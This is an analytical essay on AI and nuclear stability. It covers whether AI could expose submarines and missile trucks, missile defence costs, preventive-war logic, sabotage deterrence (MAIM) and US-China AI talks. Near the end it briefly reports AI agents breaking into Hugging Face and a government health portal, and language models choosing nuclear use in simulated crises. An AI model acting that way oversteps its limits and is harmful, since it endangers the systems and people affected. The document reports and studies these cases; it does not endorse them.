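Small forces are easier to destroy completely. If a country has four submarines and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one, it has a 66% chance of sinking all four. But against a country with both forces, even an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has only about a 9% chance of destroying them all. Building more launchers also helps the defender. With 400 instead of 200, the attacker's chance of complete success would fall from the 13% in the table to about 2%.

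These figures assume that the attacker's chances of destroying each launcher are independent. If instead its method had a 99% chance of working against all the launchers and a 1% chance of failing against all of them, each launcher would still face a 99% chance of destruction, and an average of two would still survive. But the chance of destroying all 200 would rise from 13% to 99%.

A single breakthrough could therefore matter more than years of steady progress. Let r be the chance that a new method exposes every launcher, and suppose the attacker falls back on its old methods if it doesn't. The chance of complete success is then

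r + (1 − r)qⁿ.

If q rose steadily from 90% to 98%, the attacker would still have less than a 2% chance of destroying all 200 launchers. A discovery with a 50% chance of exposing every launcher would give the attacker a 50% chance of destroying them all.

Shared weaknesses can also save the victim, because one trick that fools the attacker's AI might protect every launcher. The attacker can't rehearse against the real force, so it would have to risk an attack based on a guess about r.

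### Finding submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. The ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in the Atlantic in 2009.

AI's most plausible contribution is to combine many weak signals, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances and faint wakes on the surface. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in an area divided into 200,000 patches. A sensor that detects 99% of submarines, but also reacts to one empty patch in 1,000, would produce about 200 false alarms and ten real detections. If a navy added a second, equally good sensor of a different kind and counted only the patches where both reacted, the false alarms would almost disappear. The navy would still have an 82% chance of finding all ten submarines.

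That calculation works only if the two sensors' errors are unrelated. A storm might confuse both, and an enemy could build decoys to do the same. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Pimpale has more confidence in new sensors. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in certain conditions, and he expects laser satellites to see as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. That is much deeper than NASA's ICESat-2 laser satellite, which can measure the seabed only to about 40 metres, in very clear water. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale concedes that none of these technologies would be decisive alone and that mass production is the biggest uncertainty. He still thinks that sufficiently capable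 AI could make a rival's submarines visible within two to four years.

Winter-Levy doubts that drones could cover enough ocean. Most have low endurance, and an enemy could sabotage those in waters it controls. He cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

The Cold War record partly supports both sides. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring their missiles within range, and the United States listened for them with microphones on the seabed. When longer-range missiles let the submarines stay near home, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet communications. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

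Pimpale concludes that the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy agrees that it tracked them better than most people realise, but says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. They disagree partly about how good the tracking would need to be for such a strike. The advantage didn't last. In 2018 a retired US naval intelligence officer doubted that the Navy could reliably find even China's relatively noisy submarines in a crisis.

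If discovery speeds up, submarine builders might not be able to catch up again. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, which would bring a century's worth of progress at the old pace by 2040. No navy could redesign and replace its submarines that quickly. Boats of the same class also share a hull design and engine type, so a method that exposed one might expose them all. This is only a scenario, however. Better superconductors could make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough from using AI to search for them.

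The difficulty of finding submarines also depends on whose they are. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters near home, so the United States would have a smaller area to search but would meet resistance. American submarines spread out across the deep ocean, so China would have to search a far larger area.

### Finding missile trucks

Russia and China also carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. Pimpale points out that in peacetime these trucks mostly sit in garrisons at known locations. A surprise attack would therefore have few hidden targets to find apart from submarines at sea. In a crisis, the trucks would disperse to forests, tunnels and back roads. A disarming strike would be easiest in peacetime, when a government has the least reason to order one. It would become much harder if the victim noticed preparations for it.

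Once the trucks are moving, information about their location quickly goes out of date. A truck that travels at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 15 minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After an hour the area is about 5,000 square kilometres, although roads and terrain rule out much of it. The search area grows with the trucks' speed and the time taken to analyse images, so faster analysis shrinks it.

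This is a promising job for AI. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and that China parades its launchers in public, which provides pictures for training AI. Crews' habits may also reveal where they are. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces through patterns in their operations.

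Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, goes further and claims that AI, combined with drones, sensors in space and hacked phones, already provides a new ability to track and destroy mobile targets. He compares this to insurance apps that learn how a customer drives, although customers install those apps in return for a discount, while missile crews try to hide.

Past predictions of this kind have been too optimistic. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles, but a later survey for the US Air Force couldn't confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher. In 1996 the head of the Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. That period ended in 2025 without any public sign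 that a country could do this to a major power's dispersed missile forces.

The defences can be cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers. If the decoys led the attacker's AI to dismiss 1% of the real trucks as fakes, an attacker that would otherwise have destroyed 99% of the trucks would destroy about 98%. Its chance of destroying all 200 would fall from 13% to less than 2%.

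### Can AI see through deception?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more sensors and faster computers won't make war transparent. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out his two reasons.

First, some of the data will be wrong, including some that the enemy has planted. An analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and collecting more reports won't necessarily provide one, because the enemy may have planted those too.

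The second reason is the computing time needed to tell launchers from decoys. If sensors detect 40 vehicles and each could be either, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and each additional vehicle doubles the number. Extra data can eliminate some combinations, but working out which ones fit all the data may take longer than a commander has.

Lin admires the book but notes that its second argument applies only to the worst cases. Many real situations may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The Stratego program Ataraxos, for example, needed only a small sample of the possible enemy arrangements to beat the world champion. But a program can win most of its games even if it occasionally overlooks an unlikely arrangement. In a disarming strike, that mistake might mean missing a submarine in an unexpected place, which could then retaliate.

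Geist's argument about false data is stronger, because AI can also help the side that is hiding. An article he co-wrote for War on the Rocks describes "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically. They could, for example, add signs of fakery to a country's genuine radio messages so that an enemy's AI never learns to tell real from fake. The defender also knows its own launchers and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what the tricks are.

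This advantage depends on knowing which sensors to hide from. Crews who cover their trucks against cameras may still be visible to a sensor they don't know about, at least until they discover it.

### Delaying the order to retaliate

Missile silos cannot be hidden, but a government can plan to launch on warning, firing its missiles before the incoming warheads land. An attacker might target the warning systems and communications that make this possible. An attack on a shared command system could stop many launchers at once, whereas an attacker would have to hunt missile-carrying trucks one by one.

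Nuclear states try not to rely on any single part of their command systems. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system is made up of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground. If an attacker already knows where a bunker is but can't easily destroy it with bombs, AI can't help much.

Both sides of the debate consider cyber operations the more plausible danger. Nuclear command systems contain old software, which almost certainly has flaws that AI could find. Many of these systems have no connection to the internet, but the Stuxnet malware reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear site. Even so, Pimpale thinks full control of a warning system is unlikely and expects AI mainly to confuse it or slow it down.

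A ten-minute delay could matter a great deal for missiles in silos but very little for a submarine that can retaliate the next day. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

The attacker also couldn't be sure that its malware would work. It could test the malware only on a copy of the network, built from whatever its spies had learned. Keeping hidden access to the real network for months would risk discovery, and the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

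### Shooting down the survivors

Missile defence could make an imperfect first strike much more useful. Suppose each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, and the defence has an independent probability d of stopping each missile that survives. The chance that nothing gets through is

[1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)]ⁿ.

With 200 launchers and q at 99%, a defence that stops 90% of missiles would raise that chance from 13% to 82%. The same defence would have almost no chance of stopping all 200 missiles if they were launched together. A rival might therefore fear even a defence that could not stop its full arsenal, because it might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

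One surviving submarine could still launch a large retaliation, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Pimpale counts 44 current American interceptors and gives each a 55% chance of success. At that rate, a defence would need nine interceptors per warhead to have at least a 90% chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of 100. That is 900 interceptors, or 9,000 if each warhead came with nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the real one.

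Pimpale argues that AI could make nuclear retaliation unreliable by making interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, which gives the attacker the cost advantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. But if each warhead required nine interceptors, they would cost $900,000, almost as much as the missile. If the interceptors were 90% reliable, three per warhead would be enough, at $300,000, but nine good decoys would raise the total to $3 million. Telling warheads from decoys could therefore matter as much as cutting the price of interceptors.

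A tenfold saving also looks optimistic given the accounts Pimpale cites for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated both categories and changed nothing else, total costs would still be between a third and a half of their current level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making products and providing launches by roughly 70% to 80%.

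Pimpale partly answers this with the example of a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference comes from development and testing costs, which companies spread over very few units. AI could well make such components cheaper, but there is much less evidence that it can do the same for the factories, fuel and launches that a large defence system needs.

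Even an affordable system would take years to deploy, and rivals would notice. Pimpale envisages one with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. In the meantime, a rival could build more missiles and decoys or find another way to deliver a warhead. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop.

### How fast could a rival adapt?

Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and his critics is about speed. Pimpale thinks a country with much better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could devise the next one. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to develop the ability to disarm a rival.

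Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that a country doesn't need the best AI to build decoys, cover its roads or add launchers. They also expect the leading country to need time to test new systems, change its plans and persuade its own officials. But they accept that if AI advanced faster than rivals could respond, there could be dangerous periods in which retaliation was unreliable.

The most dangerous advance might be one that nobody else could see. A country that covered the ocean with sensors would alert its rivals, but if it used better AI to analyse pictures and signals it already collected, they might notice nothing and have no reason to move their launchers or change their routines.

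According to NOSI's *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that mutual vulnerability was ending because the American arsenal was growing while Russia's decayed and China's stayed small. Russia and China could see this American advantage and responded. Russia has since modernised its forces, and China has built hundreds of silos and roughly tripled its number of warheads. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that Lieber and Press renewed their warning 17 years after first making it.

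### How many cities would a leader risk?

People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about what a leader would do. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been part of American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20.

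Suppose a leader values the result of a successful strike at 10, and each surviving missile would destroy one city. If q, the chance of destroying each launcher, were 90%, an arsenal of 200 launchers would have 20 survivors on average. If q were 99%, it would have two. A leader who counted each lost city as a loss of 1 would strike at 99%, where the expected loss is 2, but not at 90%, where it is 20. A leader who counted losing any city at all as a loss of 100 would not strike in either case, because even at 99% there is an 87% chance that at least one missile survives. An improvement in AI that raised q from 90% to 99% would therefore change only the first leader's decision.

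Lieber and Press later found that missiles had become much more accurate. Pimpale argues that future improvements would allow much smaller warheads, so a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. He thinks this could weaken the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. His estimate doesn't include the people who would die if the victim managed to retaliate.

Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads without any way to test whether the system was right. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union, which gives some support to her scepticism.

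That example is less reassuring in a crisis. In peacetime, a president loses nothing by not attacking, but one who is convinced that the enemy is about to launch may think the choice is between losing two cities and losing 20. Even an imperfect ability to find the enemy's missiles could then be tempting.

### The danger of feeling vulnerable

The potential victim doesn't know its launchers' chance of surviving an attack either. If a government has 200 launchers and each has a 10% chance of surviving, it can expect 20 to remain. If it wrongly believes that a rival's AI has cut that chance to 0.1%, it will think it has an 82% chance of losing them all, and may act on that belief.

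Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. It warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about missile locations might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security", according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries take when they bring AI into their nuclear forces.

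A frightened government can protect its missiles in ways that make an accident more likely. It can drive its launchers faster, send them fewer messages, let junior commanders decide when to fire, or rely more on launch on warning. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason China moved towards launch on warning.

Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years. If it waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates, a false alarm is unlikely to start a war. If it plans to launch on warning and has a 5% chance of believing each false alarm, it has about an 18% chance of launching by mistake over 40 years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a policy meant to protect against an unlikely attack could create a greater risk than the one it guards against.

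A government might also try to sabotage its rival's AI programme or attack it before the gap grew too wide. Safer responses include building more submarines and protecting communications better, though a rival may see even these as preparations for an attack. Lalwani recommends that nuclear states search their own command systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, and avoid describing AI as a wonder weapon that will belong to whichever country builds it first.

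A treaty could limit sensor satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, because it would give up an advantage for little in return. Some limits would also be harder to verify than others. Countries can count silos through inspections and satellites with telescopes, but a program that finds missile trucks in old photographs could run in any large data centre. Even a country without such a program would struggle to prove it to a worried rival.

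## Would a lead in AI be decisive, and would rivals act to prevent it?

A lead in AI might let a country win a short regional war, but it probably wouldn't let it dominate a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons. Rivals may still try to stop the leader because they fear what the lead could become. They are more likely to sabotage an AI project in secret than to start a war over it, since sabotage costs less and is easier to deny. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but that does little to ease either government's fear of falling behind.

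### The claim of a wonder weapon

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might suddenly give one country a "decisive wonder weapon". AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. Mitre, who developed the argument with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, gave the example of a program so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not hit back with a cyberattack of its own. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

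Mitre described a possibility to plan for and did not forecast when it might happen. Even his example would leave the enemy's nuclear missiles in place. Such a weapon would be decisive only if it arrived suddenly, its owner could turn it into usable force, and rivals could neither copy it in time nor counter it cheaply.

Even steady progress in AI can produce a military surprise, because a modest gain in reliability can double the number of cyberattacks a model completes. But rivals often get some warning. Seven months passed between OpenAI's "High" cyber rating for one model and its first "Critical" rating, so foreign governments that followed the news had time to prepare. A state laboratory could keep such progress secret for longer.

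The most detailed replies to the claim are in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and thinks armed forces and economies will need more than a few years after that to absorb it. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, so his date may prove too late. His estimate of how long absorption will take is more reliable, because it depends on how fast large organisations change.

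Another contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, emphasises that turning a brilliant design into a working force takes thousands of decisions, on everything from building factories to training troops. The people making these decisions disagree and keep information to themselves, and Fearon doubts that intelligence alone can solve these problems.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI as an information technology, like the first digital computers. On this view, AI has a military effect only when it is connected to something physical, such as a fighter jet or an enemy's water plant. Mitre partly agrees. He told the senators that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. But the objection mostly doesn't apply to his own example, a cyber weapon, because an army can use one without building a factory.

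### How long would a lead last?

A simple calculation shows why adoption matters so much. Suppose the leader makes a discovery and needs F months to put it into service. The follower makes the same discovery L months later and needs f months. The leader then has the weapon to itself for

W = L + f − F months.

If both countries need two years to field the weapon and the follower is seven months behind, the leader has a seven-month monopoly. The monopoly would be just as long if both needed ten years or one week. But if the leader needs 24 months and the follower only 15, W is −2, and the follower fields the weapon two months before the leader.

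Seven months is a realistic figure for L. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that China's best models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Late in 2025 it put the average lag of open models, which anyone can download, at about three months. Both estimates compare published models on general tests, so they leave out anything laboratories haven't released. They are also weak evidence of how far apart the two countries' torpedoes are. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said after the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

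A lag that stays the same in months can become more dangerous if AI progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a country with a seven-month lead has AI that can do tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival's can. If the length doubles every two months, the same lead means tasks about 11 times as long. A country that used AI to accelerate its own AI research could therefore widen the gap in capability even if its rival was never more than seven months behind.

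Espionage, by contrast, can cut L to almost nothing, because a spy can steal the file containing a trained model. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may prefer their country to be a "fast follower". They would let American companies do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and trust China to use them more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private laboratory had built. A government with this plan would not want to attack American AI projects, because it would be relying on them.

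The obvious precedent for a decisive lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which Soviet spies helped to end in 1949. The monopoly didn't stop Stalin from tightening his hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The precedent is imperfect because American stockpiles were small at first, but it suggests that even a very powerful weapon may give its owner less influence over rivals than people expect.

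### What could a rival do without catching up?

A follower that can field a counter doesn't need the same weapon. If the leader starts a three-year programme, and the follower notices after one year and needs 18 months to respond, the counter is ready in month 30, six months before the weapon. Weisiger sees this pattern in Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and nets. He adds that any system giving one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's preferred target. The leader would have to keep replacing its losses, so its advantage would depend on its factories as well as its software.

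Fearon imagines the contest as a series of moves in which rivals counter each advance in AI. If AI made the oceans transparent, for example, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships. He has no counter to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he points out that no defence would work if AI could be assumed to have any power imaginable.

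These counters matter most for nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks changed the nature of conflict between great powers. Before 1945, the bigger and more skilful side usually won a war between them. Nuclear states compete by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can prevail if it cares more about the prize. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2% of China's, yet none of its neighbours can safely invade it. Even an enormous AI-driven economy wouldn't change that unless it also made a reliable disarming strike possible.

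Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection, and so does territory that a nuclear power cares about only moderately. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Fearon worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also concedes that AI could make conventional operations much more powerful for a while if it could find every intruder in its owner's networks and shut down the enemy's communications.

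The wonder-weapon claim is most convincing for a war over an island. A seven-month monopoly is short compared with the life of a submarine, but the critical phase of such a war might last only weeks. Winning it would be a serious strategic gain, though far short of global dominance. Weisiger doubts that even a nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

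### Why would a rival strike before the balance shifted?

Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it will do, and Mitre gives the same warning. Even if the sceptics are right and no one needs to attack an AI laboratory, a government that expects to be helpless in five years may consider preventive action, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

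Fearon explained the logic in 1995, and the political scientist Robert Powell later generalised it. They asked why two governments would fight a war that destroys things both value, when they could instead divide the stakes according to their strength. Part of the answer is that a country growing stronger can't make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is strong.

A state that is behind in AI can do better by fighting now than by waiting, even though both sides lose value in a war. Suppose the whole dispute is worth 1, and a war would destroy 0.25 of that value, with the follower losing 0.15 and the leader 0.1. The follower has a 0.5 chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.35 to it. If it waits, the leader's AI will cut that chance to 0.2. The leader would then have a 0.8 chance of winning, so war would be worth 0.7 to it, and it would accept no settlement that gave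 it less. The follower would get at most 0.3 from a settlement, which is less than the 0.35 it can expect from fighting now.

In general, let p₁ be the follower's chance of winning today and p₂ its chance later, and let c and k be the costs of war to the follower and the leader. Without compensation, the follower strikes if

p₁ − c > p₂ + k, or p₁ − p₂ > c + k.

A rival would go to war to prevent a lead in AI only if it expected its chance of winning to fall by more than the two sides' combined war costs. Small changes in these numbers can reverse the decision.

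| Change from the example | War now is worth | Most that peace later can offer | The follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.30 | Strikes unless compensated |
| Its later chance of winning is 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Can afford to wait |
| War costs it 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Can afford to wait |
| War costs the leader 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Can afford to wait |
| Its later chance of winning is zero | 0.35 | 0.10 | Strikes unless the compensation is large |
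| Nuclear retaliation raises its cost to 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Waits |

A follower may decide against waiting even when it could get an acceptable peace later. If its chance of winning a later war is 0.3, it could receive 0.40 in a generous peace but only 0.15 in a harsh one, because that is all it could get by fighting then. To wait, it needs some reason to expect the leader to offer a generous peace when the leader no longer has to.

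In the original example, the leader would gladly compensate the follower for keeping the peace, because war today is worth only 0.4 to the leader and peace later is worth at least 0.7. The follower needs a benefit worth at least 0.05 now, in a form the leader can't take back. Access to an AI model over the internet would be poor compensation, because the leader could cut it off at any time. A copy of the model would be much better and would also leave the follower less far behind, though the leader might be very reluctant to hand it over. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, proposes using advanced chips with remote off-switches to enforce safety agreements. The off-switches would make those chips useful for enforcement but poor compensation.

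Governments that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes acted to stop it and sometimes held back. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's rearmament would make a war unwinnable within a few years, though historians still argue about how much this fear drove their decisions. In the early 1960s American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

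AI differs from both cases because nobody knows how large the shift would be. Suppose the follower's chance of winning stays at 0.5 unless AI turns out to be as powerful as the follower fears. Without the shift, peace could be worth up to 0.6 to the follower. A follower that expects the best available terms should strike only if it is more than 83% sure that the shift is coming.

That complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Ambiguity can cause misjudgements, but in this example it is also the main reason to wait. Brundage objects to speed because he believes a hurried race makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state which thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel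 it has to strike first.

### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The follower also has options short of war. Mueller's list of targets includes data centres, chip factories, power lines and researchers, and the methods range from missile strikes to tampering that the victim never notices. Suppose that sabotage lowers the follower's payoff by only 0.02 and has a 30% chance of preventing the shift. On the best terms available in each case, the follower's payoff is then 0.37 from sabotage, 0.35 from war and 0.30 from doing nothing.

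In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, by means ranging from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If each side knows the other will do this, neither should try for dominance.

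AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, doesn't center on retaliatory strikes. It works mainly by denial, because sabotage makes a bid for dominance less likely to succeed. A government that thinks it can hide or protect its project therefore has little reason to hold back.

#### Would anyone see the bid for dominance?

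Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on a red line as clear as a nuclear explosion. There is no equally clear sign that a company's next model is the start of a bid for world power. An AI project might advance in hundreds of small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

Intelligence agencies would also make mistakes. Suppose that 10 out of 500 large training runs are real bids for dominance, and that spies correctly flag eight of them but also flag 10% of the other 490. If every flagged run were sabotaged, 49 of the 57 targets would be ordinary projects. Better spying may not help much, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues' collection, because civilian and military AI are often the same system. An inspector would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell civilian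 from military use.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose more transparency about data centres, which would help with detection, and escalation ladders that each side announces in advance, which would clarify red lines. But a government would have to accept transparency before it felt threatened by sabotage, and the information it disclosed would also help a saboteur choose targets.

#### Would sabotage stop it?

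The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Refining MAIM* accepts the theory's account of why rivals would be tempted to interfere, but doubts that sabotage could stop the target's progress. An attacker might destroy half the computers midway through a six-month training run spread across several sites. If the owners had saved their work, the remaining three months of work would take six, so the run would finish three months late. That delay is less than half of China's average lag, and a government with spare data centres in allied countries would lose even less time.

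Quiet tampering could do more harm, since engineers might spend months looking for the cause of a bad result. But it makes a poor threat, because a government can't deter a rival without proving it has access to the rival's computers, and it will probably lose that access once it does. Sabotage may also drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear effort in secret.

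MAIM also requires both sides' AI projects to stay vulnerable, but each country has good reason to protect its own. Mueller recommends hardening AI facilities, hiding them and building spares, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defence and signed a treaty in 1972 to limit it. An equivalent treaty for AI would have to limit how well companies protect their own data centres, which security officials would find hard to justify.

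#### Would it stay limited?

A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. In the earlier example, sabotage was worth 0.07 more to the follower than doing nothing. If sabotage could also lead to a nuclear war that the follower valued at −1, a risk of about 5% would cancel that advantage. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. That would make escalation less likely after a strike, but it would make leaders more willing to order one.

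Covert sabotage is less likely to lead to open war but more likely to cause confusion about who is responsible. Mueller notes that threats of punishment work badly when the victim can't tell who attacked. A training run might fail because China, a criminal gang or a rival company sabotaged it, or because a cable was faulty.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without a written doctrine. On this view, MAIM's measures manage an impulse that already exists. The prediction is persuasive because secret sabotage fits how states have treated rivals' nuclear programmes, but it doesn't establish that the result would be stable. Nuclear deterrence took years of crises to settle into recognisable rules, and a nuclear first strike, unlike secret sabotage, was certain to be noticed.

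### What have the United States and China agreed?

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced two arrangements with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that one was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which would meet by November. The other was a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

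Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. On 10 November he said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of that summit, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

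Until then, the agreement had produced a commitment to talk and an outline of a hotline. The hotline could still be valuable. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would likely be used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, and Australia said one had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, a quick call from Washington might prevent Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

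The channel would be less useful against deliberate sabotage. A government that had ruined a rival's training run would have a strong reason to call it an accident, and the rival would know that. Each false or doubtful alert would make the next true one harder to believe.

Neither arrangement does much about the shift in power that could make a follower strike, because neither limits the leader's progress or gives the follower anything it can keep. Exchanging testing methods might show the follower that a feared model is weaker than it thought. But if the tests revealed a large lead, the follower could go from 50% to 90% certain that the shift is coming, past the point in the earlier example at which striking looks better than waiting. At present, China's belief that it can still catch up may do more to keep the peace than any agreement the two governments have signed.

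Formal limits look unlikely. Dumbacher finds that states have rarely accepted binding controls on technologies whose effects are hard to see. They have reached no agreement on military automation despite decades of using it, and talks on cyberwarfare led only to voluntary measures. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a narrower bargain, in which leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Rivals could then mistake fewer civilian projects for weapons, though a member could cheat by running military software on civilian machines.

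Compensation would address the fear of falling behind more directly, but the American government has shown no interest in it. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the country's technological lead with China, and in September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

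## Do AI advisers make crises more likely to escalate?

Language models have often used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, especially when instructed to win or given a deadline. But those models played the leaders rather than their advisers, so the results are weak evidence of what a president would do with a model's advice. AI could also make a crisis more dangerous even if no model is aggressive, because leaders may have less time to decide, trust a machine too much, or face an enemy's automated system that reacts to their own.

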